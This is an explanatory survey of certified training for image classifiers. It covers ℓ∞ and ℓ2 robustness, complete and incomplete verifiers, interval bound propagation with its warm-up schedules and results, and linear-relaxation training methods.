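# Robust training as a way to raise certified lower bounds on neural network robustness

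## What a certified bound is and how training can raise it

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small to see. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no alteration up to a stated size can change the network's answer. For most networks, including many that withstand the best known attacks, researchers can find almost no such proofs. Since about 2017, they have therefore looked for ways to train networks so that these proofs succeed, a practice they call certified training. It usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs, and much of the research is about reducing this loss.

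### Scores, margins and allowed changes

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. For an image, the numbers are brightness values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The margin at a labelled input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a positive margin means the answer is right. An adversarial example is an input very close to a correctly classified one but with a negative margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of provable networks, traces the discovery of adversarial examples to two groups working independently a little over a decade ago. It also describes what followed, which is the main reason for wanting proofs. Researchers propose a defence and show that it stops the known attacks,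 and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

Two definitions of "very close" are in common use. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x contains every input in which no single value differs from x by more than ε. It is a cube with sides of length 2ε. The ℓ2 ball contains every input within straight-line distance ε of x. An attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can shift every pixel by up to ε at once. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined change across the whole image, which the attacker can concentrate in a single pixel or spread thinly over many.

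The same radius means different things in the two norms. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 differs from the centre by 2/255 in every value, so its straight-line distance from the centre is √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.43, which is 55 times the nominal radius. A proof that covers ℓ2 radius r therefore guarantees only ℓ∞ radius r/√d, where d is the number of input values. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this conversion to turn certificates at ℓ2 radius 0.435 into certificates at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. The opposite conversion is nearly useless, because an ℓ∞ proof at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of just 0.008. A score of 60% at one radius in one norm therefore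 can't be compared with a score of 50% at another radius in the other norm without a conversion that loses most of the guarantee.

Four datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of images at 64 by 64 pixels, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of full-sized photographs, which researchers usually crop to 224 by 224. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that retrains the main ℓ∞ methods under equal conditions, uses the ℓ∞ radii below for the three smaller datasets. Salman and colleagues report results at the remaining radii.

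| Dataset | Values per input | ℓ∞ radii | ℓ2 distance to a corner of that ℓ∞ ball | ℓ2 radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 2.8 and 8.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 0.43 and 1.74 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.43 | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two of its 256 brightness levels. The MNIST radii are much larger, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so a person can still read them after a change of 0.3.

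### Three quantities that papers call a lower bound

For a fixed input and radius, the worst-case margin is the smallest margin at any point in the ball. A verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, computes a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, the network gives the right answer everywhere in the ball, which completes the proof. A negative bound is inconclusive because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose.

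One can instead fix the input and look for a certified radius, a number that provably does not exceed the distance from the input to the decision boundary, measured to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. Some classifiers give such a radius directly. For the rest, a verifier that checks one fixed radius at a time can find one by bisection, halving the radius after a failure and increasing it after a success.

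Papers' main results tables report certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at that radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which the network is right throughout the ball of radius ε, whether or not anyone can prove it. Adversarial accuracy, the share on which a given attack fails to cause an error, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified inputs that the network classifies correctly, and it is an upper bound on all three. Certified and adversarial accuracy are occasionally equal, which gives the true robust accuracy exactly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested an MNIST classifier at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. They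 found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and proved the rest robust, so the network's true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

Certified accuracy counts only correct answers because a robustness proof shows only that the network's answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. They also stress that robustness and provability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier's distance from an input to the decision boundary can always be calculated exactly, even when that distance is tiny. Training can therefore raise a certified bound in two ways. It can move the decision boundary away from the data, which increases the true robustness, or change the network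 so that the verifier underestimates that robustness by less. Most methods do some of each, and it is often hard to tell how much.

### Complete and incomplete verification

An incomplete verifier replaces the exact set of outputs that the network can produce over the ball with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains it. The worst margin in the relaxation is quick to find, and it is a safe lower bound because the relaxation includes every output in the exact set. However, the relaxation also includes outputs that no real input produces. If one of these has a negative margin, the verifier has to return "unknown", even for a robust input. The relaxation that takes the least computation tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from layer to layer.

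A complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs and, given enough time, either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. Under a time limit, Tjeng and colleagues note, it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only some of its queries, although a longer limit will resolve more. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the network, the verifier and the time budget, so two papers that certify with different tools measure slightly different things.

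The difficulty comes from the activation function. Most of these networks alternate linear layers with ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If every ReLU stayed in one state over the whole ball, the network would be linear there and the worst margin would be easy to compute. But if n ReLUs can each be on or off, a naive search faces up to 2ⁿ linear cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) extends this result to networks with a single layer. Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for changes measured in the ℓ1 norm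 (the sum of the changes to all values), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true distance unless P = NP. Some older papers make the stronger claim that the time must grow exponentially or nearly so, but they assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch report in their blog *Computational Complexity*. The NP-hardness results still stand, and little changes in practice, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

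Modern complete verifiers use branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the framework and illustrates it on a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. Its two ReLUs compute a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), its output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y always exceeds −5. A crude bound treats a and b separately. Each can reach 4, so the bound is y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove the property. Branch and bound splits the problem on the state of one ReLU. If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero, then b = 0 and y ≥ −4. If it is negative, then a = 0 and again y ≥ −4. Both bounds are above −5, so the property holds. On a real network, the verifier keeps a list of open cases, discards each one whose lower bound is high enough to prove the property, and splits the others again,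 until the list is empty or it finds a counterexample. It could split the input region instead, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the source of the verifier in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, describes that as inefficient for inputs with many dimensions, and its verifier splits only on ReLUs.

Verification time depends less on the size of the network than on the number of unstable neurons, the ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because they could show in advance that a large fraction of them never switched. When they computed the preliminary bounds without restricting the input to the small ball, the mean time for one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so training can help by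 producing a network that is easier to verify.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but that choice still matters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools now combine branch and bound with bound computations on graphics processors. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from six networks that had already been through certified training. Given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries, the winning tool left 2,994 unresolved. For one widened network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the unresolved share was 14.33%, so its certified accuracy of 60.28% may be many points below its true robust accuracy.

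Networks trained without certified training are far harder to certify. Mao and colleagues used the standard attack-based method to train CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most ℓ∞ studies use, on CIFAR-10. At radius 2/255, it resisted a strong suite of attacks on 72.41% of test images. They then tried to prove robustness for the first ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and could not prove it for any of them. Ten images alone could not rule out a certified accuracy of 10 or even 20%, but the result was the same in all five of their combinations of dataset and radius, and for a second attack-based training method. Even on MNIST at radius 0.1, where attacks failed on 98.97% of images, they could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

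### Training from below and from above

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a loss L small on average over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave robust training its standard form by putting the worst case inside the average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

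Here y is the correct label and δ is any change to the input within the chosen ball. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with such a change, and training adjusts the network's weights to minimize it. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no allowed change to that input can cause an error.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at training time, since that is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training puts an attack in its place. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

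xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign of the gradient of L at xₜ )

Each step moves every input value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and Π then brings the result back into the ball if it has left. After a few steps, the network trains on the point PGD has reached instead of the original image. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust this procedure. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, and no number of restarts can rule these out.

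Certified training replaces the inner maximum with a number that is certain to be at least as large. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, makes this simple. If mᵢ is the correct class's score minus the score of rival class i, the loss equals log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), which grows as any of the mᵢ shrinks. Take a safe lower bound on each mᵢ from an incomplete verifier, put these bounds into the formula, and the result cannot be less than the loss at any point in the ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call this the verified loss. The whole arrangement is then

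loss at the attacked point ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

and the two kinds of training push on the same quantity from opposite sides.

In an invented example with two classes, an image has a true worst-case margin of 0.4, so the network is robust on it. An attack gets the margin down only to 1.0, while a loose relaxation guarantees only that it stays above −3. The loss is 0.31 at the attacked point, 0.51 at the true worst case and 3.05 by the relaxation. Adversarial training uses the loss at the attacked point, which is already small and does not reward tightening the relaxation. This partly explains why networks trained this way are so hard to certify. Certified training changes the network to reduce the relaxation's loss, even though most of that loss comes from the looseness of the relaxation and not from any real weakness. These changes also make the network less able to fit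 the data. Kaulen and colleagues describe the resulting networks as generally far worse on clean inputs than conventionally trained ones.

A training loss is sound if it is never below the true worst-case loss. Several of the most successful methods instead train on an unsound estimate between the loss found by an attack and the upper bound from a relaxation. This estimate can be above or below the true worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a verifier proves them on the trained network, whatever loss was used in training.

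*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists three routes to a certificate. Most work on ℓ∞ changes uses the first, relaxation. The second is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate, its Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this rate, with a small correction that depends on the norm, gives a certified radius from a single evaluation of the network, without an external verifier. The third, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. It works with a network of any size or design and was the first of the three to work on ImageNet, but its certificates are mostly for ℓ2 changes and hold only with high probability. Salman and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each input.

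## Interval bound propagation: training on the simplest bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of any relaxation and tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. On most networks, its bounds are too loose to prove anything. Yet *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. IBP can work this well because training can change the network until the bounds are no longer loose.

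Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) were the first to train a certifiably robust network on interval bounds, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Their method, DiffAI, comes from abstract interpretation, a technique that analyses a computer program by running it on sets of inputs at once. DiffAI offers several kinds of set, some more precise and some faster. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) focused on the crudest kind, the box, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They got much better results from it by changing the loss, the treatment of the last layer and the training schedule.

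### From pixel limits to a training loss

Suppose that a linear layer computes Wz + b and that each of its inputs zⱼ lies in a known interval. Describe the interval by its centre μⱼ and its radius rⱼ, which is half its width. Then zⱼ = μⱼ + tⱼrⱼ for some tⱼ between −1 and 1, and the layer's i-th output is

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼμⱼ + bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼtⱼrⱼ

Only the last sum varies. It is largest when every tⱼ is 1 or −1 with the same sign as its weight, which makes it Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and smallest when all the signs are reversed. The rule for a linear layer is therefore

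new centre = Wμ + b
new radius = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At the input, the centre is the image itself and every radius is ε. Convolutions are linear too, so they follow the same rule.

ReLU is simpler to bound because its output never falls as its input rises. The new limits are therefore ReLU(lower limit) and ReLU(upper limit). An interval wholly above zero passes through unchanged, one that straddles zero loses its negative part, and one wholly below zero becomes the single point 0.

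Bounding a linear layer takes one matrix product for the centres and one for the radii, so bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice. When Gowal and colleagues timed a small MNIST network, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven attack steps took 8.5 seconds, and an earlier certified method by Eric Wong and colleagues, which uses a tighter relaxation, took two minutes.

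The last layer yields an interval for each class's score. In the worst case, the correct class scores at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. IBP training uses the cross-entropy on these worst-case scores as its verified loss.

Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound at the final step. The margin over rival i is the score of the correct class y minus the score of i, and both scores are weighted sums of the same last hidden neurons. Bounding the two scores separately gives a radius of Σ(|W_yj| + |Wᵢⱼ|)rⱼ, where rⱼ is the radius of neuron j. Subtracting the weights first gives Σ|W_yj − Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, which is never larger. For example, if a neuron has radius 1 and both classes give it a weight of 3, it adds 6 to the first radius and nothing to the second. On MNIST at radius 0.4, this step raised the certified accuracy of a small network by 0.7 to 3.9 points, depending on the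 loss. The gain for a large network was at most 0.3 points. Replacing the softplus loss used by Mirman and colleagues with cross-entropy had a larger effect, raising certified accuracy by 4.4 points on the small network and 1.9 on the large one.

### Two networks that compute the same function

A tiny example shows both why intervals fail and how training can repair them. Let x₁ lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, and let a network compute the margin

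m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5

The inputs have centres 1 and 0, and both have radius 0.5. Each of the two sums inside the ReLUs has centre 1 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it lies between 0 and 2. Neither sum can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing in this region, and the true margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 2x₂ + 1.5. Its minimum is 0.5, at x₂ = −0.5, so the network is robust.

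The interval calculation can't prove it. The margin's centre is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 and its radius is 1 + 1 = 2, so its interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5. The margin could reach −0.5 only if the first sum were 0, which requires x₁ = 0.5, while the second was 2, which requires x₁ = 1.5. The intervals don't record that both sums depend on the same x₁. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with the function x − x, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives it limits of −1 and 1.

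In the example, x₁ influences the margin along two paths, with total weights of +1 and −1. These cancel in the function, but they add up in the radius rule because it uses absolute values.

Now take a second network:

m = 2·ReLU(x₂ + 0.5) + 0.5

Here x₂ + 0.5 has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so it lies between 0 and 1 and the ReLU again changes nothing. The margin is 2x₂ + 1.5, as before. Its interval has centre 1.5 and radius 1, so it runs from 0.5 to 2.5. The lower limit equals the true minimum and is above zero, so the proof succeeds.

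Training can tighten a loose bound without making the classifier worse along the way. Suppose we reduce the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1 − t in both sums of the first network, and add t/2 to each sum. For every t from 0 to 1, both ReLUs stay on and the margin is still 2x₂ + 1.5, but the interval's lower limit is now t − 0.5, which rises from −0.5 to the exact value, 0.5. The verified loss falls along this whole path, while the ordinary loss stays constant, so ordinary training has no tendency to follow it.

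Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. An accurate classifier that a complete verifier can certify therefore has a counterpart that interval bounds can certify. But the theorem puts no practical limit on the counterpart's size and does not show how to train it. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites later work showing that interval-certified robustness has fundamental limits.

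### Why training collapses, and the two schedules

If training starts on the verified loss at the full radius, it usually fails. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, explain why by following the average interval width through an untrained network. A neuron with n inputs multiplies the average width by n times the average absolute weight. The ReLU then halves it, because before training an interval's centre is as likely to be negative as positive. Each layer therefore multiplies the average width by

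(n/2) × average |W|

Standard initial weights make this factor large. They are meant to keep ordinary signals at a steady size. The positive and negative terms in such signals mostly cancel, so a sum of n terms grows only like √n, whereas interval widths add without cancelling and their sum grows like n. With the common Xavier initialisation, the factor is √n/4. For CNN7, it is 1.3 at the first layer (n = 27), between 6 and 8.5 at the other convolutions, and 45 at the hidden fully connected layer (n = 32,768). Multiplied together, these factors widen the intervals more than 100,000-fold.

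With bounds this wide, the worst-case scores barely depend on the image, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the network ignore its input. A network that gives all ten classes the same score for every image has intervals of zero width and a verified loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, which is far lower than an untrained network's. Gowal and colleagues appear to have seen this on MNIST, where none of the models they trained at the full radius from the start got above 11.35% accuracy. A network that always predicts "one" would get the same score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones.

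Their main remedy was to start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly. At ε = 0 the intervals have no width, so the worst-case scores equal the actual scores and the loss is the ordinary one. Each small increase in ε widens the intervals slightly, and training can shrink the weights responsible before the bound becomes too loose to reflect the image. On MNIST, they trained for 2,000 steps at ε = 0 and raised ε over the next 10,000. On CIFAR-10, these two phases took 5,000 and 50,000 steps out of 100,000. They also found that it helps to finish training with ε above the radius to be certified. For radius 0.3 on MNIST they used a final ε of 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 they used one 10% above the radius.

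The second schedule concerns the loss itself:

loss = κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · verified loss

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls as ε rises, ending at either 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result. While κ is above 0, part of the loss rewards classifying images correctly, however loose the bounds are. Changing κ does not alter the intervals. Gowal and colleagues credit the κ schedule with higher clean accuracy and a better balance between clean and verified accuracy, but they call the ε schedule necessary.

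### The results of 2018

Gowal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks. The small one had two convolutional layers and 8,300 hidden neurons, the medium one had four layers and 47,000 neurons, and the large one had five layers and 230,000 neurons. The large network produced the MNIST results below. The results also include SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. The last column comes from an exact solver like Tjeng and colleagues'. The solver had ten minutes for each image, with a looser method as a fallback. Any image still unresolved counted as a failure.

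| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, IBP | Adversarial accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, intervals only | Certified accuracy, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.35% | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 96.10% | 95.47% | 95.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 89.66% | 84.99% | 85.12% |
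| SVHN, 0.01 | 94.87% | 85.18% | 67.54% | 60.65% | 62.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.34% | 70.16% | 54.91% | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.34% | 49.49% | 34.77% | 31.56% | 32.04% |

Some of these results were large advances at the time. The best earlier certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 was 80.68%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues put the previous best at 21.78%, although another method had reached 26.67% at a very slightly smaller radius. On SVHN, IBP only matched an earlier method, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it did worse than the tighter relaxation of Wong and colleagues, which had reached a certified accuracy of 53.89%. IBP reduced clean accuracy by about one point or less on MNIST but by 34 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 may also be partly due to adversarial training, which Shi and colleagues, citing a later paper, say was part of the procedure.

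The two certified columns are the best evidence that training tightens the bound. On MNIST at 0.3, the solver could prove robustness for only 0.16% more of the test images than plain interval arithmetic, which proves nothing on most networks. The gap is widest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, at almost six percentage points, because a smaller radius means narrower intervals, which put less pressure on the network to change. Gowal and colleagues also saw the bound tighten on a toy problem with 13 points in a square. The interval box around the network's possible outputs began far too large and shrank toward them during training.

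Training the CIFAR-10 networks took 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's TPU processors. A run of 350 epochs with smaller batches reached 28.30% certified accuracy at 8/255, nearly four points lower.

### A shorter recipe

Most of that time went to keeping training stable. Shi and colleagues see the long warm-up, during which ε rises, as a slow way to find good starting weights for the final radius, and they try to find such weights more directly.

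They first changed the initial weights. Drawing each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n makes the growth factor exactly 1, so the average interval is as wide at the last hidden layer as at the first. For a layer with 1,152 inputs, these weights are about 19 times smaller than those from Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks. The drawback is that ordinary signals shrink as they pass through the layers.

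The other obstacle was dead neurons. If a neuron's interval lies wholly below zero, the ReLU maps it to the single point 0, so the neuron adds no width to later layers. Training can therefore always tighten the bound by switching neurons off, but a neuron that is off for the whole ball contributes nothing to the classification and passes back no gradient. Shorter warm-ups left more neurons in this state.

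Batch normalisation, a standard layer that subtracts the average of each neuron's input over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, counteracts this. Shi and colleagues compute both numbers from the unperturbed images and apply them to the lower and upper limits alike. This shifts the intervals back towards zero, so that fewer lie wholly below it. They put batch normalisation after every hidden layer, whereas earlier IBP networks had it after some layers at most. They also tested its two operations separately on CNN7, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With neither, 90.6% of neurons were off throughout the ball and 7.4% were on throughout. The share that were on throughout rose to 13.5% with subtraction alone, 16.9% with division alone and 21.3% with both. Certified accuracy rose from 30.1% with neither to 34.4% with both.

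Two penalties, or regularisers, act only during the warm-up. The width penalty applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The neuron-state penalty compares the neurons that are on throughout the ball with those that are off throughout it, and applies when one group contributes more than twice as much as the other to either the average or the variance of the layer's interval centres. Both penalties fade to zero as ε approaches its target, so the final epochs use the verified loss alone.

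The warm-up consists of one epoch at ε = 0, then 80 epochs in which ε rises, first exponentially and then linearly. Training then continues for 79 epochs at the full radius. Shi and colleagues removed the components one at a time or in combination. The table gives averages over five runs of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified using interval bounds alone.

| Components | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
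|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same, with the new initial weights | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| The same, with the new weights and the width penalty | 46.92% | 33.26% |
| The same, with the new weights and the neuron-state penalty | 46.71% | 33.54% |
| The same, with both penalties but standard initial weights | 47.55% | 33.66% |
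| Everything | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained, nearly all of it from the one extra layer after the hidden fully connected layer. The new initial weights do slight harm on their own and help only in combination with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weaker signals may hamper the early epochs, when training is still close to ordinary training, and the effect of the starting weights can fade before ε gets large. Batch normalisation also undoes part of that effect, since dividing by a small standard deviation widens the intervals again. The differences among the last few rows are small, but the standard deviations between runs were only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Clean accuracy mostly rose with certified accuracy, so these gains did not come from giving up clean accuracy.

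The best of the five complete runs certified 34.97%. Earlier IBP training had reached 31.56% after 3,200 epochs, and the best related method on a conventional network had reached 33.38% after 2,000. Shi and colleagues estimate the training time at 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 45 processor-hours for the schedule of Gowal and colleagues. Warm-up length still mattered, since a version with 20 epochs of rising ε and 70 in total certified only 31.19%. The recipe also beat plain IBP at every other radius they tried, including 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where it certified 52.85% compared with 51.25%.

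The full recipe's advantage over plain IBP is smaller when plain IBP also gets batch normalisation and the same number of epochs. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the full recipe reached 17.64% certified accuracy after 80 epochs, compared with the previous best of 15.86% after 800. Plain IBP with batch normalisation after every hidden layer reached 17.16%, also after 80 epochs. Much of the apparent progress since 2018 therefore came from adding batch normalisation, which would have improved plain IBP too.

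The recipe has since become standard. Mao and colleagues report that every IBP-based method in their benchmark uses the initial weights, the warm-up penalties and batch normalisation. With better tuning, they raised plain IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to 55.99%. They also found that existing code often computed the clean loss with one set of batch averages and the verified loss with another. The two losses therefore belonged, in effect, to slightly different networks, which prevented training on a mixture of them. Mao and colleagues fixed this by setting the averages once per batch. The mistake may help to explain why later work came to regard the κ schedule as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues returned the schedule to the settings they tune automatically, along with the lengths of the two warm-up phases and the weight of the penalties.

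## Training on tighter linear bounds, and why it often works worse

Interval bounds are loose because they don't record which neurons depend on the same pixels. Linear bounds keep that information by bounding each neuron with a weighted sum of the inputs, so two paths that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound. Researchers were training networks on linear bounds before IBP became popular. This sometimes produces better networks than interval training at small radii, but at larger radii it usually gives lower certified accuracy and takes far longer, even though linear bounds are tighter.

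### A triangle around each ReLU

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, relax one ReLU at a time. Suppose that a neuron's input z must lie between l and u. Only an unstable ReLU, with l negative and u positive, needs relaxing, and they replace its graph with the smallest convex set that contains it. This is a triangle with three sides:

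output ≥ 0
output ≥ z
output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z between −1 and 1, the upper line is z/2 + 1/2 and the triangle has an area of 1/2. Interval arithmetic allows the whole rectangle between heights 0 and 1, which has an area of 2.

Putting a triangle around every unstable ReLU makes all the constraints on the network linear, so finding the lowest margin that satisfies them is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. But each program has as many variables as the network has neurons, and training would have to solve one for every image and every rival class at every step.

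Wong and Kolter use the linear program's dual to bound its minimum without solving it. Every linear minimisation has a dual, which is a maximisation. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints, even if it is not optimal, has a value no higher than the original program's minimum, so that value is a safe lower bound on the margin. They showed that the dual's constraints have the form of a network run backwards, much like the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. One pass from output to input therefore gives a valid bound.

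The pass starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons plus a constant. It replaces each unstable neuron with a straight line, an upper line if the neuron's weight is negative and a lower line if the weight is positive. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. For the lower line, the dual allows any αz with α between 0 and 1, and Wong and Kolter choose α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the same substitution continues down to the pixels. It ends with

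margin ≥ a·x + b for every x in the ball

The lowest value of the right-hand side is a·x₀ + b − ε Σ|aⱼ|, where x₀ is the unmodified image.

A variant of the earlier two-input example shows the gain over intervals. Let the margin again be

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5

but with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Both sums now run from −0.5 to 1.5, so both ReLUs are unstable and their lines have slope 0.75. The first ReLU is at least 0.75(x₁ + x₂), and the second is at most 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.375. After subtraction, x₁ cancels and m ≥ 1.5x₂ + 1.125, which never falls below 0.375. The true minimum is 0.5. Intervals set the first ReLU to 0 and the second to 1.5, which gives a bound of 0 and proves nothing.

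The backward pass needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute them one layer at a time, treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons. For training, they put the bounds on the margins into the cross-entropy loss. Every step is differentiable, including the computation of l and u, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise this loss.

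On MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, a small convolutional network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 98.20% and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. PGD failed on 95.89% of images, so certified accuracy was at most 1.7 points below the true robust accuracy. With ordinary training, the same architecture had 98.93% clean accuracy and no certified images. Training on the bound raised the typical certified radius of a correctly classified digit from about 0.007 to 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, certified accuracy was 65.47%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.64% to 78.27%. The MNIST run took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

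At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published a certified training method based on semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation than linear programming. It applied only to fully connected networks with two layers and reached 65% certified accuracy on MNIST. On networks that small, Wong and Kolter found that their own method certified more images but misclassified more clean ones.

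### Random projections for larger networks

The sum Σ|aⱼ| is the slow part of the bound, because computing it requires the full list of coefficients for every hidden neuron. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates the sum using the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If one multiplies the coefficients by independent standard Cauchy numbers and adds the products, the total is a Cauchy variable scaled by Σ|aⱼ|. The median absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is 1, so the median absolute value of several such totals estimates Σ|aⱼ|. This method passes a fixed number of random vectors through the network, so the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of hidden neurons. The estimate can be too high or too low, which does little harm in training, but a certificate still requires the exact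 sum.

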